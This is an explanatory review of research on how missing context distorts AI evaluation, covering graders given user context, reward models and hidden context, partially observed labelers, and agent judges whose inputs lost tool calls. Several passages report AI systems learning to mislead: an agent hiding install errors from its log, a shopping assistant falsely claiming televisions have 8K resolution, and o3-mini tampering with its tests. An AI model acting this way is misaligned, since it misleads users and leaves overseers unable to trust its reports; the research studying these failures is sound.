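- neither the answering models nor the graders saw the context
- only the graders saw it
- both saw it

Five AI judges graded each pair on all 1,881 queries, and none of them judged its own answers. People recruited online graded 100 queries per pair in each condition, with three people per query, for 2,700 ratings in all.

The paper reports that context raised agreement, meaning the share of graders who gave the majority verdict, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Three people choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would average 63% agreement. Without context, people scored 66% to 71%, only 3 to 8 points above chance. When only the graders saw the context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points among the AI judges and by 3 to 5 points among people, but none of the increases among people was statistically significant.

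Context also changed which model won. The table shows the first model's lead over the second in percentage points, calculated from the published win rates.

| Graders, and who saw the context | GPT-4o over Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B over Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, nobody | −9 | +21 | −15 |
| People, graders only | −10 | +9 | −13 |
| People, graders and models | +20 | +31 | +15 |
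| AI judges, nobody | −14 | 0 | +16 |
| AI judges, graders only | +8 | −10 | −6 |
| AI judges, graders and models | +36 | +51 | +28 |

The paper's main example is GPT-4o, which lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash when neither the models nor the judges had context about the user, and beat it easily when both did. Much of that reversal came from the models writing different answers when given the context, and GPT-4o evidently adapted better.

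The "graders only" rows are the relevant ones for information mismatch, because the answering models still knew nothing about the user. In these rows, context reversed the AI judges' ranking in two pairs and turned a tie into a clear win in the third. It reversed none of the human graders' rankings, though each of those is based on fewer than 100 queries.

The difference may be partly due to new instructions that the AI judges received along with the context. They were told to check each follow-up answer and favor the response that satisfied more of them. People also rated each response against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference, but they weren't told to decide by the count. With context, the AI judges called a tie less than 1% of the time, compared with 6% to 8% without it, while people called more ties in two of the three pairs. We would expect this if the judges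 were counting satisfied requirements and people were not. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the change in the judges' verdicts came from knowing the user.

### The same test with newer judges

The models in that study are long out of date, but later work with newer ones has found larger effects. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which covered low, medium and high vulnerability. The two rating prompts had the same scoring rules and differed little apart from the profile, so this study is a better test of the effect of information alone.

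Without a profile, the judge rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". When it saw that the user was highly vulnerable, it rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, it rated them 5 to 6. If the informed ratings were right, the blind judge was fair or slightly harsh for users with low vulnerability and much too generous for highly vulnerable ones. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the informed judge's ratings against those of human experts.

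They also tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. When the question included up to five personal facts, scores for the models' answers to highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The blind judge still rated those answers about a point higher than the informed judge did.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, applied the beginner-and-specialist comparison to programming. They gave three AI judges, including GPT-5.1, descriptions of four invented users and had the judges compare two models' solutions to 100 coding problems. The table shows how often GPT-5.1's solution beat that of GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model.

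| Wording of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten in the user's voice | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

The original wording gave the answering models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, no information about the user. Each solved about 94% of the problems, so the verdicts depended mostly on style. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. When the problem itself showed that the user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 adapted and usually won.

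Two of the three judges were also the models being compared, but the third, independent judge gave similar results for the original wording (7% for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer). Six graduate students agreed with the judges on 89% of verdicts for a small set of original problems, which the researchers had chosen partly because the judges agreed on them. Agreement was lower on the rewritten problems, and that sample was too small to support a conclusion.

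The design also partly explains the size of the swing. Each description listed what the user liked in an answer, so the judges were partly following instructions. The result shows that they can apply a stated preference, but not that real beginners have that preference.

### How much of a conversation labelers need

In a conversation, the user has already supplied some context, so the evaluator doesn't have to invent any and only has to decide how much to show raters. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (*Context Does Matter*, 2024) tested the effect of that choice with 40 conversations in which one person asked for a film and another recommended one. Three crowdworkers rated each reply for relevance, meaning whether the film fitted the request, and three rated its usefulness to the user. Those rating usefulness also saw what the user said next.

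| What labelers saw besides the current exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request, quoted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement of the user's need by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

More conversation helped labelers agree on relevance. Without it, they tended to rate more replies relevant, much like a judge that passes answers when evidence is missing. The full conversation lowered agreement on usefulness. Siro and colleagues think this is because the conversation sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, the reply might suggest a film that had already come up, and the user might then promise to watch it. One labeler could call that reply useless and another useful.

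Showing a single sentence from the user's early messages did better on both ratings than showing the whole conversation. A simple rule picked the sentence by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". Showing GPT-4's statement of the need did no better than showing nothing. The user's words were evidently more useful than a model's account of them, at least in these short conversations, where people rarely changed their minds.

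Labelers who saw none of the earlier conversation agreed fairly well with one another about usefulness, and so did those who saw all of it, but the two groups' labels matched on only 15% of replies. A judge validated against one group would therefore have failed against the other. The study covered 40 conversations and had no ratings from the original users, so it can't establish which group was right.

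### Claims that depend on earlier turns

Factual checks can also go wrong when the checker doesn't see the earlier conversation. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that answer from a retrieved document. In one conversation, the assistant said that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. It repeated this later when comparing him with Michael Jackson, but the document for that turn covered only Jackson. A checker with only that document would call the Elvis claim unsupported, even though an earlier turn had established it.

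Three linguistics students relabeled 227 turns from four existing collections, after software had split each turn into separate claims. Their verdicts differed from the original labels on 60 turns (26.4%). Only six of these were like the Elvis turn, where the earlier conversation made a claim checkable. The students rejected another 52 that the original labelers had accepted. Of those, 34 contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, and 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The last two disagreements involved garbled text.

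Missing context therefore explains a tenth of the disagreements. The rest probably reflect closer reading and different rules, since the students graded claim by claim and could not count an opinion as verified. The researchers deliberately included extra conversations with likely contradictions and refusals to answer, so the 26.4% is not an error rate for the collections.

Earlier turns matter much more when the task is to notice that an assistant has contradicted itself. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 500 conversations, half of which contained a contradiction. With their usual method, which compares each new claim with a list of earlier claims, GPT-5 caught 15% of the contradictions. When it also received the full conversation, it caught 86%, and fewer of its alarms were false. The list left out context needed to recognize contradictions. For example, if an assistant mentions a brother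 in the city and later a brother elsewhere, the claims conflict only if they are about the same brother, which may be clear only from the full conversation.

### When the user is invented

One objection to writing context for a query is that it replaces many arbitrary assumptions with one. In the antibiotics example, telling every grader that the user is a beginner raises agreement from 58% to 100%. Telling them that the user is a specialist also raises it to 100%, but the other answer wins. In both cases the graders still don't know who asked, so if the real user was someone else, they agree because they share a wrong assumption. The rise in agreement that Malaviya and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts improved.

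The researchers checked whether the invented context was plausible. People who reviewed it for 154 queries considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. But a realistic answer may not be a common one. GPT-4o chose among the answers, and the researchers did not compare its choices with the circumstances of real users.

The objection has less force when evaluators vary the user and report each result separately. Kempermann and colleagues did this with their levels of vulnerability, and a single average would have hidden the problem they found. Malaviya and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of user, and the answers appeared to suit Western and better-off users best. This method still relies on the judge's assumptions about what each group needs, which may be poor. Gemini's ratings correlated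 with people's at 0.65 for age groups but only 0.28 for economic circumstances.

Real users are the better authority when an evaluator can reach them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tests a research assistant that adapts to its user. It treats simulated users and AI judges as "necessary but insufficient" checks before a study with real people.

Even real users do not always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose which of two answers they would rather receive, and ten of them repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a judge that knows everything relevant about a user will still sometimes disagree with that user.

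## Reward models trained on choices whose reasons they cannot see

In the cases so far, missing information mostly distorted a system's reported score. Developers also train models on people's choices between answers, so the same gaps can change how a model behaves.

The standard method for training chatbots on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the data available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers, the labeler's choice and often a timestamp. They don't show what the labeler had read or the reasons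 for the choice.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, the probability that a labeler prefers a is

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability that one response is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

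The formula gives each answer a single score and treats disagreement between labelers as noise, which is most common when two answers have similar scores. This works reasonably well for labelers who have the same information and tastes but are sometimes careless, but poorly for two groups who reliably make opposite choices because only one has read the source.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

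*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Its examples include the labeler's identity, the date, and the instructions the labeler was following. A source document that only some labelers had read would also count.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when labelers' choices depend on information the reward model can't see, ordinary training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a well-known voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers it to another answer. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a reward model flexible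 enough to give any answer any score, conditions that real training meets only roughly.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as their actual averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the order stays the same when training includes a common penalty on large scores.

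Suppose a traveler asks whether an insurance policy covers a canceled flight. Answer A correctly says that it does, but only after a 12-hour delay. Answer B says that it always does, which is false. Answer C just tells the traveler to call the insurer. The 60% of labelers who haven't read the policy rank the answers B, A, C. The other 40% have read it and rank them A, C, B, because they prefer an unhelpful answer to a false one.

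A beats B with 40% of labelers and beats C with all of them, so its average is 0.7. B beats each of the others with 60%, so its average is 0.6. The reward model therefore prefers the correct answer. But suppose the informed labelers think that even a partly wrong answer is better than none, and rank the answers A, B, C:

| Informed labelers' ranking | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
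|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 40% | 100% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A, B, C | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

B now overtakes A, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each answer as half a win against itself. In the top row this gives 0.63 for A and 0.57 for B, in the same order.)

With the rankings in the top row, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put A about 0.3 above B. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of labelers will prefer A to B, but 60% actually prefer B. More data would not correct this error, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates.

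In both rows, B beats each of the other answers in a head-to-head majority vote. The Borda count can fail to pick such an option, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known defect. In the top row, this defect helps because most of the labelers hadn't read the policy.

The example also shows why labelers may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a weakness of RLHF that Siththaranjan and colleagues identify. If the informed labelers prefer B to C, they can still make A win by claiming the opposite.

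The outcome also depends on which answers developers choose to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on choices without a separate reward model. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

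The same thing can happen in the insurance example. In the top row, if A and B are equally common, A stays ahead only while C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. A developer who removed most of the unhelpful answers from the data could therefore end up training the chatbot to give the false one.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is a slight convenience for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money.

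A developer might prefer to rank answers by their average value to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary training produces this ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer independently and the noise meets some mild conditions. Careless labeling may roughly fit that description, but labeling without having read the policy doesn't, because it specifically favors answers that sound right and are wrong.

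They also proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the other half, so b is better by 1 point on average. If b is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, it is worse by 1 point on average. Half of the users choose b in both cases, so the data are identical. Shirali and colleagues show that a modified version of DPO can approximate the average more closely if each choice comes with another choice by the same person.

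When labelers disagree because only some of them have read the policy, though, the developer wants the ranking of those who have read it, not the average. The others don't have a different need that the chatbot should serve, and many would presumably change their minds if they read the policy. But anonymous choices don't show which labelers have read it.

### Learning a range of scores for each answer

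Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide distribution means that people's choices about an answer conflict in ways its text doesn't explain. More data won't necessarily narrow it, because the conflict comes from hidden context and not from a shortage of data. A cautious developer can then train the chatbot on a score near the bottom of each distribution, which penalizes answers that some labelers strongly reject.

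In the insurance example, 60% of labelers rank B best and 40% rank it worst, so B should have a wide distribution, and a cautious score would probably favor A. The method would help less if the informed labelers ranked B second, because everyone would then rank A and B in the top two and neither would stand out as risky.

The experiment used choices between chatbot answers that Anthropic had collected. Some labelers had chosen the more helpful answer, and others the less harmful one. The prompts largely revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the criterion hidden context. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful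 answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

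With the best cautious score, the jailbreak rate was just over half that of the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data, and accuracy was two points lower. Both versions that learned a distribution had higher jailbreak rates than the ordinary model until the researchers used the cautious score.

The method also detected missing information. In the mean-and-deviation version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data and 77% with the harmlessness data, but only 53% with both.

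This is a small demonstration with an old model. GPT-3.5 matched the original labels only 63% of the time when it labeled for the same purpose. The researchers tested how reward models ranked answers but did not use those reward models to train a chatbot. The hidden context was a difference in instructions, and the researchers did not test whether the method works as well when some labelers lack a source.

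Other researchers have tried to separate the groups of labelers. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) object that a distribution of scores can't predict what a particular person prefers. Their method infers a person's hidden context from a few of their choices and adjusts the scores to match. They report improvements of 10% to 25% over existing methods. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn a set of reward functions meant to include one for each group. They point out that separate distributions for each option don't show whether the same group loses every time. They say this matters for tasks with several steps but not for scoring single chatbot answers.

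Either method might separate the labelers who had read the insurance policy from those who hadn't. But the split would look like a difference in taste, and the developer would still have to find out which group had read the policy.

### When labelers see only part of what a system did

Some labelers in the insurance example had the information they needed, but in other cases none do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it. The labelers approved, so training rewarded the wrong behavior.

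Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the labeler sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run of the system has the higher expected value. The labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with expected values in place of true ones.

Let G be the true value of a run, and G_obs the value that the labeler expects after seeing the visible part. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

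overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then define two kinds of bad behavior, both relative to a reference system. A system shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the labeler. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse, for instance because it wastes effort proving it did its work. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

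Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the labeler chooses as described, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that the developer trains as if the labeler had seen everything. Training then favors whichever system looks best on average. If that system isn't truly the best, and a truly best system doesn't look the best, then the favored system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

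For any run, apparent value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The favored system looks better than the best system but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it on average. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both. Higher overestimation error in a system that also looks better is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error in a system that is also worse is called overjustification.

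### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software for a user and a labeler who sees only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Success adds 10 points, and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent chooses to suppress error messages.

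If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there, which totals 1 point, or it may have hidden a failure, which totals −5. A labeler who considers these equally likely will value the run at the average, −2. A run with a failure in the log totals −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes the run look 2 points better, although it is actually 1 point worse.

The table gives average values for two situations, calculated from the paper's formulas. In one, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and the labeler thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the other, it installs successfully only 10% of the time and the labeler is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

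| After installing the drivers, the agent | 50% success, 50% suspicion: true value | Apparent value | 10% success, 90% suspicion: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. But hiding the errors looks better to the labeler, so training teaches the agent to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. When the chance is 10%, the best policy is to stop without trying. But a suspicious labeler would assume the missing output hides a failure, so training teaches the agent to show it is hiding nothing by attempting an installation that will probably fail, which is called overjustification.

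Making labelers more suspicious is therefore only a partial remedy. When the odds of success are even, the agent stops hiding errors once the labeler's suspicion exceeds five in six, but when success is unlikely, the same level of suspicion causes the agent to waste effort.

The researchers confirmed the predicted behavior in toy simulations, where the environment had seven possible states and a program stood in for the labeler. The simulations show that the mathematics works as expected in simple cases, but they don't measure how often real training produces either failure.

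### What a model of the labeler's beliefs can recover

A developer who knew what labelers believed could try to correct for their mistaken beliefs. If labelers approved of the robot hand because they thought it was holding the ball, their approval is good evidence that they value holding the ball. Training could then reward holding the ball instead of what the hand actually did.

Lang and colleagues proved that if the developer knows exactly what the labeler believes after every possible observation, and has unlimited comparisons, the labeler's choices determine the value of every run, up to a constant that doesn't affect behavior and a remainder the researchers call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to the values that would leave the labeler's expectations, and therefore their choices, the same.

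In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The labeler's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the labeler thinks them equally likely, the choices are consistent with a value of 10 for each, but also with 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without. An agent trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors, even though the developer had modeled the labeler's beliefs perfectly.

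In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A silent log can again mean two things, but runs with unambiguous logs determine enough of the values to work out the rest.

The researchers tested four toy settings. Training that accounted for the labeler's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. In the even-odds case in the table above, the agent still hid errors after the corrected training. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory left the values ambiguous there, as it did in the even-odds case.

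No developer will know a labeler's beliefs exactly, but a further theorem shows that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, provided there is no ambiguity. When there is, some of the values that fit the data can lead to worse behavior than ordinary training does.

Another weakness is that people don't form beliefs about every step a system might have taken. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Values are then fully recoverable if the labeler's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers don't have a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré suggest adapting a large AI model to supply them. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

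### Tests on language models

Lang and colleagues' theory does not cover systems that describe their own results to the labeler. Chatbots do this routinely, and their claims alone can change what the labeler believes.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *RLHS* with shopping assistants based on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant could recommend any of three products. Only the assistant could see the table of features. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, decided what to buy, and chose the better of two conversations.

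The researchers measured each customer's actual gain. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When the simulated customers gave feedback right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while their actual gain fell. In the main test, the gain ended below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, which fits the definition of deceptive inflation well, the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

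The researchers then let the simulated customers learn how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback. Satisfaction and actual gain now rose together, and in the 8K example the assistant correctly said that none of the televisions qualified. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results. In an online study, real people also made better purchases and were more satisfied with the assistant trained this way.

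This is the best evidence here that a language model can learn to mislead when labelers lack information, because the researchers changed what the evaluator knew and the model's behavior changed too. But the models are small and old, the training feedback came from another AI model, and the researchers designed the task so that the customer had to rely entirely on what the assistant said.

An automatic grader that misses part of what happened can have the same effect. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which versions of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to write code. When the grader checked only whether the code passed its tests, the model learned to tamper with the tests, and attempts at cheating rose to nearly 80%. The model learned not to cheat when a stronger grader detected and penalized tampering. That grader had more information and a different rule, so the experiment doesn't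 separate the effects of the two changes.

Extra information can also improve the judges that supply feedback during training. *Gained in Translation* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, gave some judges what it calls privileged information. These judges were better at recognizing correct reasoning, even when the final answer was wrong, and less likely to contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Models trained on their feedback did better than models trained by judges without the information, with the largest gains on problems like those used in training. Judges without the information also preferred these models' answers, so the advantage was visible to more than the judges that had supplied the training feedback.

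*PrivacyAlign* (2026) gives the judge some of the labelers' reasoning. For each task, in which an AI agent handles personal information, people marked what was sensitive and what was relevant in two sample responses. When the judge compares new responses to the same task, its prompt includes those samples, each person's annotations, and the agent's record of tool use. The judge is instructed to treat the annotations as guidance, because labelers may disagree or overlook a leak. The annotations give the judge context that a record of choices alone would lack. But because the judge has already seen these labelers' opinions, its agreement with them on those tasks can't serve as an independent check of its accuracy.

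## Grading an agent's steps after its actions were left out

In Lang and colleagues' model, an agent could mislead a labeler by keeping errors out of a log. Evaluators can also accidentally hide an agent's actions from a judge. An agent's record is a structured data file, but the judge usually reads plain text, so developers write a program to convert the file. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline whose conversion program left out everything the agent did with its tools.

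The judge had to decide whether individual steps in the agent's work were mistakes. The human labels came from *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 agent records. Its labelers gave each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, any step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected it. Two experts labeled every record independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767), then settled the rest by discussion.

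These experts read the complete record, including everything that happened after the step they were labeling. They also had official solutions and suggested labels from three AI models. The suggestions may have swayed them, although their final labels matched the models' on only 67% to 72% of steps.

### How the tool calls disappeared

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight. The agent does this with a tool call, an instruction to another program, and often writes nothing else. Its message in the record then has an empty text field and a second field containing the cancellation tool's name and the booking number. Anyone who reads the whole record can see the cancellation. But if a conversion program copies only the text field, the judge sees a blank line marked as the agent's.

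The program in the pipeline kept the text of each message and the results that tools returned, but none of the tool calls. Xia and colleagues examined 30 records, 14 from a test of tool use and 16 from simulated customer service. From each they took two steps that involved a tool call: one that began a run of −1 labels, and the nearest earlier one labeled +1. Of these 60 steps, 53 had no text, so the judge received them blank. For the other seven, the judge received the text without the calls.

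To detect damaged files, the pipeline stored a hash of each packet, the researchers' term for the text prepared for the judge. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the code. Every packet matched its stored hash, but the pipeline had computed the hashes after the calls were removed, so a match showed only that nobody had altered the defective packet since. As with the 1,500-character limit in Cochran's study, the fault was in the script that prepared the judge's input, and no check on the finished file could reveal it.

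Xia and colleagues then built a second set of packets with the calls restored and kept the original set for comparison. Two checking programs, written separately from one list of ten requirements, passed everything. These checks could not expose the omission either, because the comparison included the defective packets on purpose. Deliberate tests later showed that the checkers also missed faults they were supposed to find.

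### How much hindsight seemed to help

The pipeline was meant to measure whether judges recognize mistakes better when they are shown what happened next, so each step came in two versions. A prefix packet ended at the step, before the tool's result, and a full packet continued to the end of the record. The judge read each packet twice, and each time it answered "yes", "no" or "cannot decide" when asked whether the step was a mistake. A step counted as flagged only if both answers were "yes".

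Let P be the number of steps flagged in prefix packets and F the number flagged in full packets. The subscript E marks the 30 bad steps and C the 30 good steps used for comparison. The measured benefit of hindsight is

G = (F_E − P_E) − (F_C − P_C)

The first bracket is the increase in flags on bad steps when the judge sees the rest of the record. The second is the increase on good steps, and subtracting it removes any general rise in suspicion. The first judge tested, Claude Opus 5, produced these counts:

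| | Bad steps, prefix | Bad steps, full | Good steps, prefix | Good steps, full | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls missing | 2 | 17 | 0 | 2 | (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13 |
| Calls restored | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 | (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2 |

When the calls are missing, the judge catches 2 of the 30 bad steps without seeing what followed and 17 after seeing the rest of the record, so hindsight appears very valuable. But if the calls are restored, the judge catches 20 without hindsight and only two more with it.

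The later text appeared to help the judge mostly because the agent's tool calls had been accidentally left out. In the original prefix packets, the judge had nothing to assess at the blank steps and declined to decide. The full packets also lacked the calls, but they included the tools' results and the later conversation, from which the judge could presumably work out what the agent had done. Of the 17 bad steps it flagged in the full packets, 14 had been blank in the prefix version.

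G fell from 13 to 2, a drop of 0.37 flags per record (95% interval 0.17 to 0.53). The remaining benefit of 2 flags is 0.07 per record (95% interval −0.05 to 0.21), which is consistent with no benefit from hindsight but also with about six extra flags in 30 records.

Seeing later events can change how a judge scores a step. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge scored the actions of an agent that had to heat a mug. When the judge saw the whole record, it gave more credit to some early actions whose purpose became clear only when the mug went into the microwave. On average, an action moved 3.3 places in the judge's ranking of the steps in its record. These results don't show that hindsight made the scores more accurate.

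Whether the judge should have hindsight depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, gave the judge what the agent had when it took the step, including the list of available tools, and nothing from later steps. This suits a judge that has to warn about mistakes as they happen. But if such a judge is scored against labels from people who read to the end of the run, some of its errors will come from steps that looked reasonable at the time.

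### What judges do with a blank step

Xia and colleagues gave the same packets to four more judges. The table shows how often each judge flagged the blank steps in prefix packets. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, cover all 60 steps and show how many more bad steps than good steps each judge flagged.

| Judge | Blank bad steps flagged (of 26) | Blank good steps flagged (of 27) | Bad minus good, calls missing | Bad minus good, calls restored |
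|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 | −1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 19 | 17 | 4 | 12 |

Claude Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" at least once on every blank step. The other four judges sometimes gave that answer too, but they also flagged many blank steps as mistakes. Three of them flagged good steps about as often as bad ones. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged noticeably more of the bad steps, possibly because earlier messages in the packet showed signs of trouble. All five judges separated bad steps from good ones better when the calls were restored.

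The other four judges did not show the same false benefit of hindsight. Their values of G were 0, 5, 4 and −1 with the calls missing, and 5, 3, 0 and 0 with the calls restored. A judge that readily flags blank steps already has a high count in the prefix packets, so the full packets add less. The same missing data can therefore make hindsight look valuable or useless, depending on the judge.

The table doesn't show which model is the better judge, because the setups differed. For example, Claude Opus 5 opened each packet as a file, while the others received the text in their prompts.

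A high rate of "cannot decide" answers might have warned the evaluators that something was wrong. But the judges had no way to report a defective packet, and the analysis treated "cannot decide" like "no", leaving the step unflagged.

If a team looked only at the bad steps, GPT-5.6 Luna would seem to have done well on the blank ones, with 20 of 26 flagged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, proposes a measure that corrects for this. Mohammadi wrote a simulated customer-support desk and a scripted agent that always follows the procedure, then inserted one fault at a time into its records. Every faulty record thus has a clean twin, and a judge's score is

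paired discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

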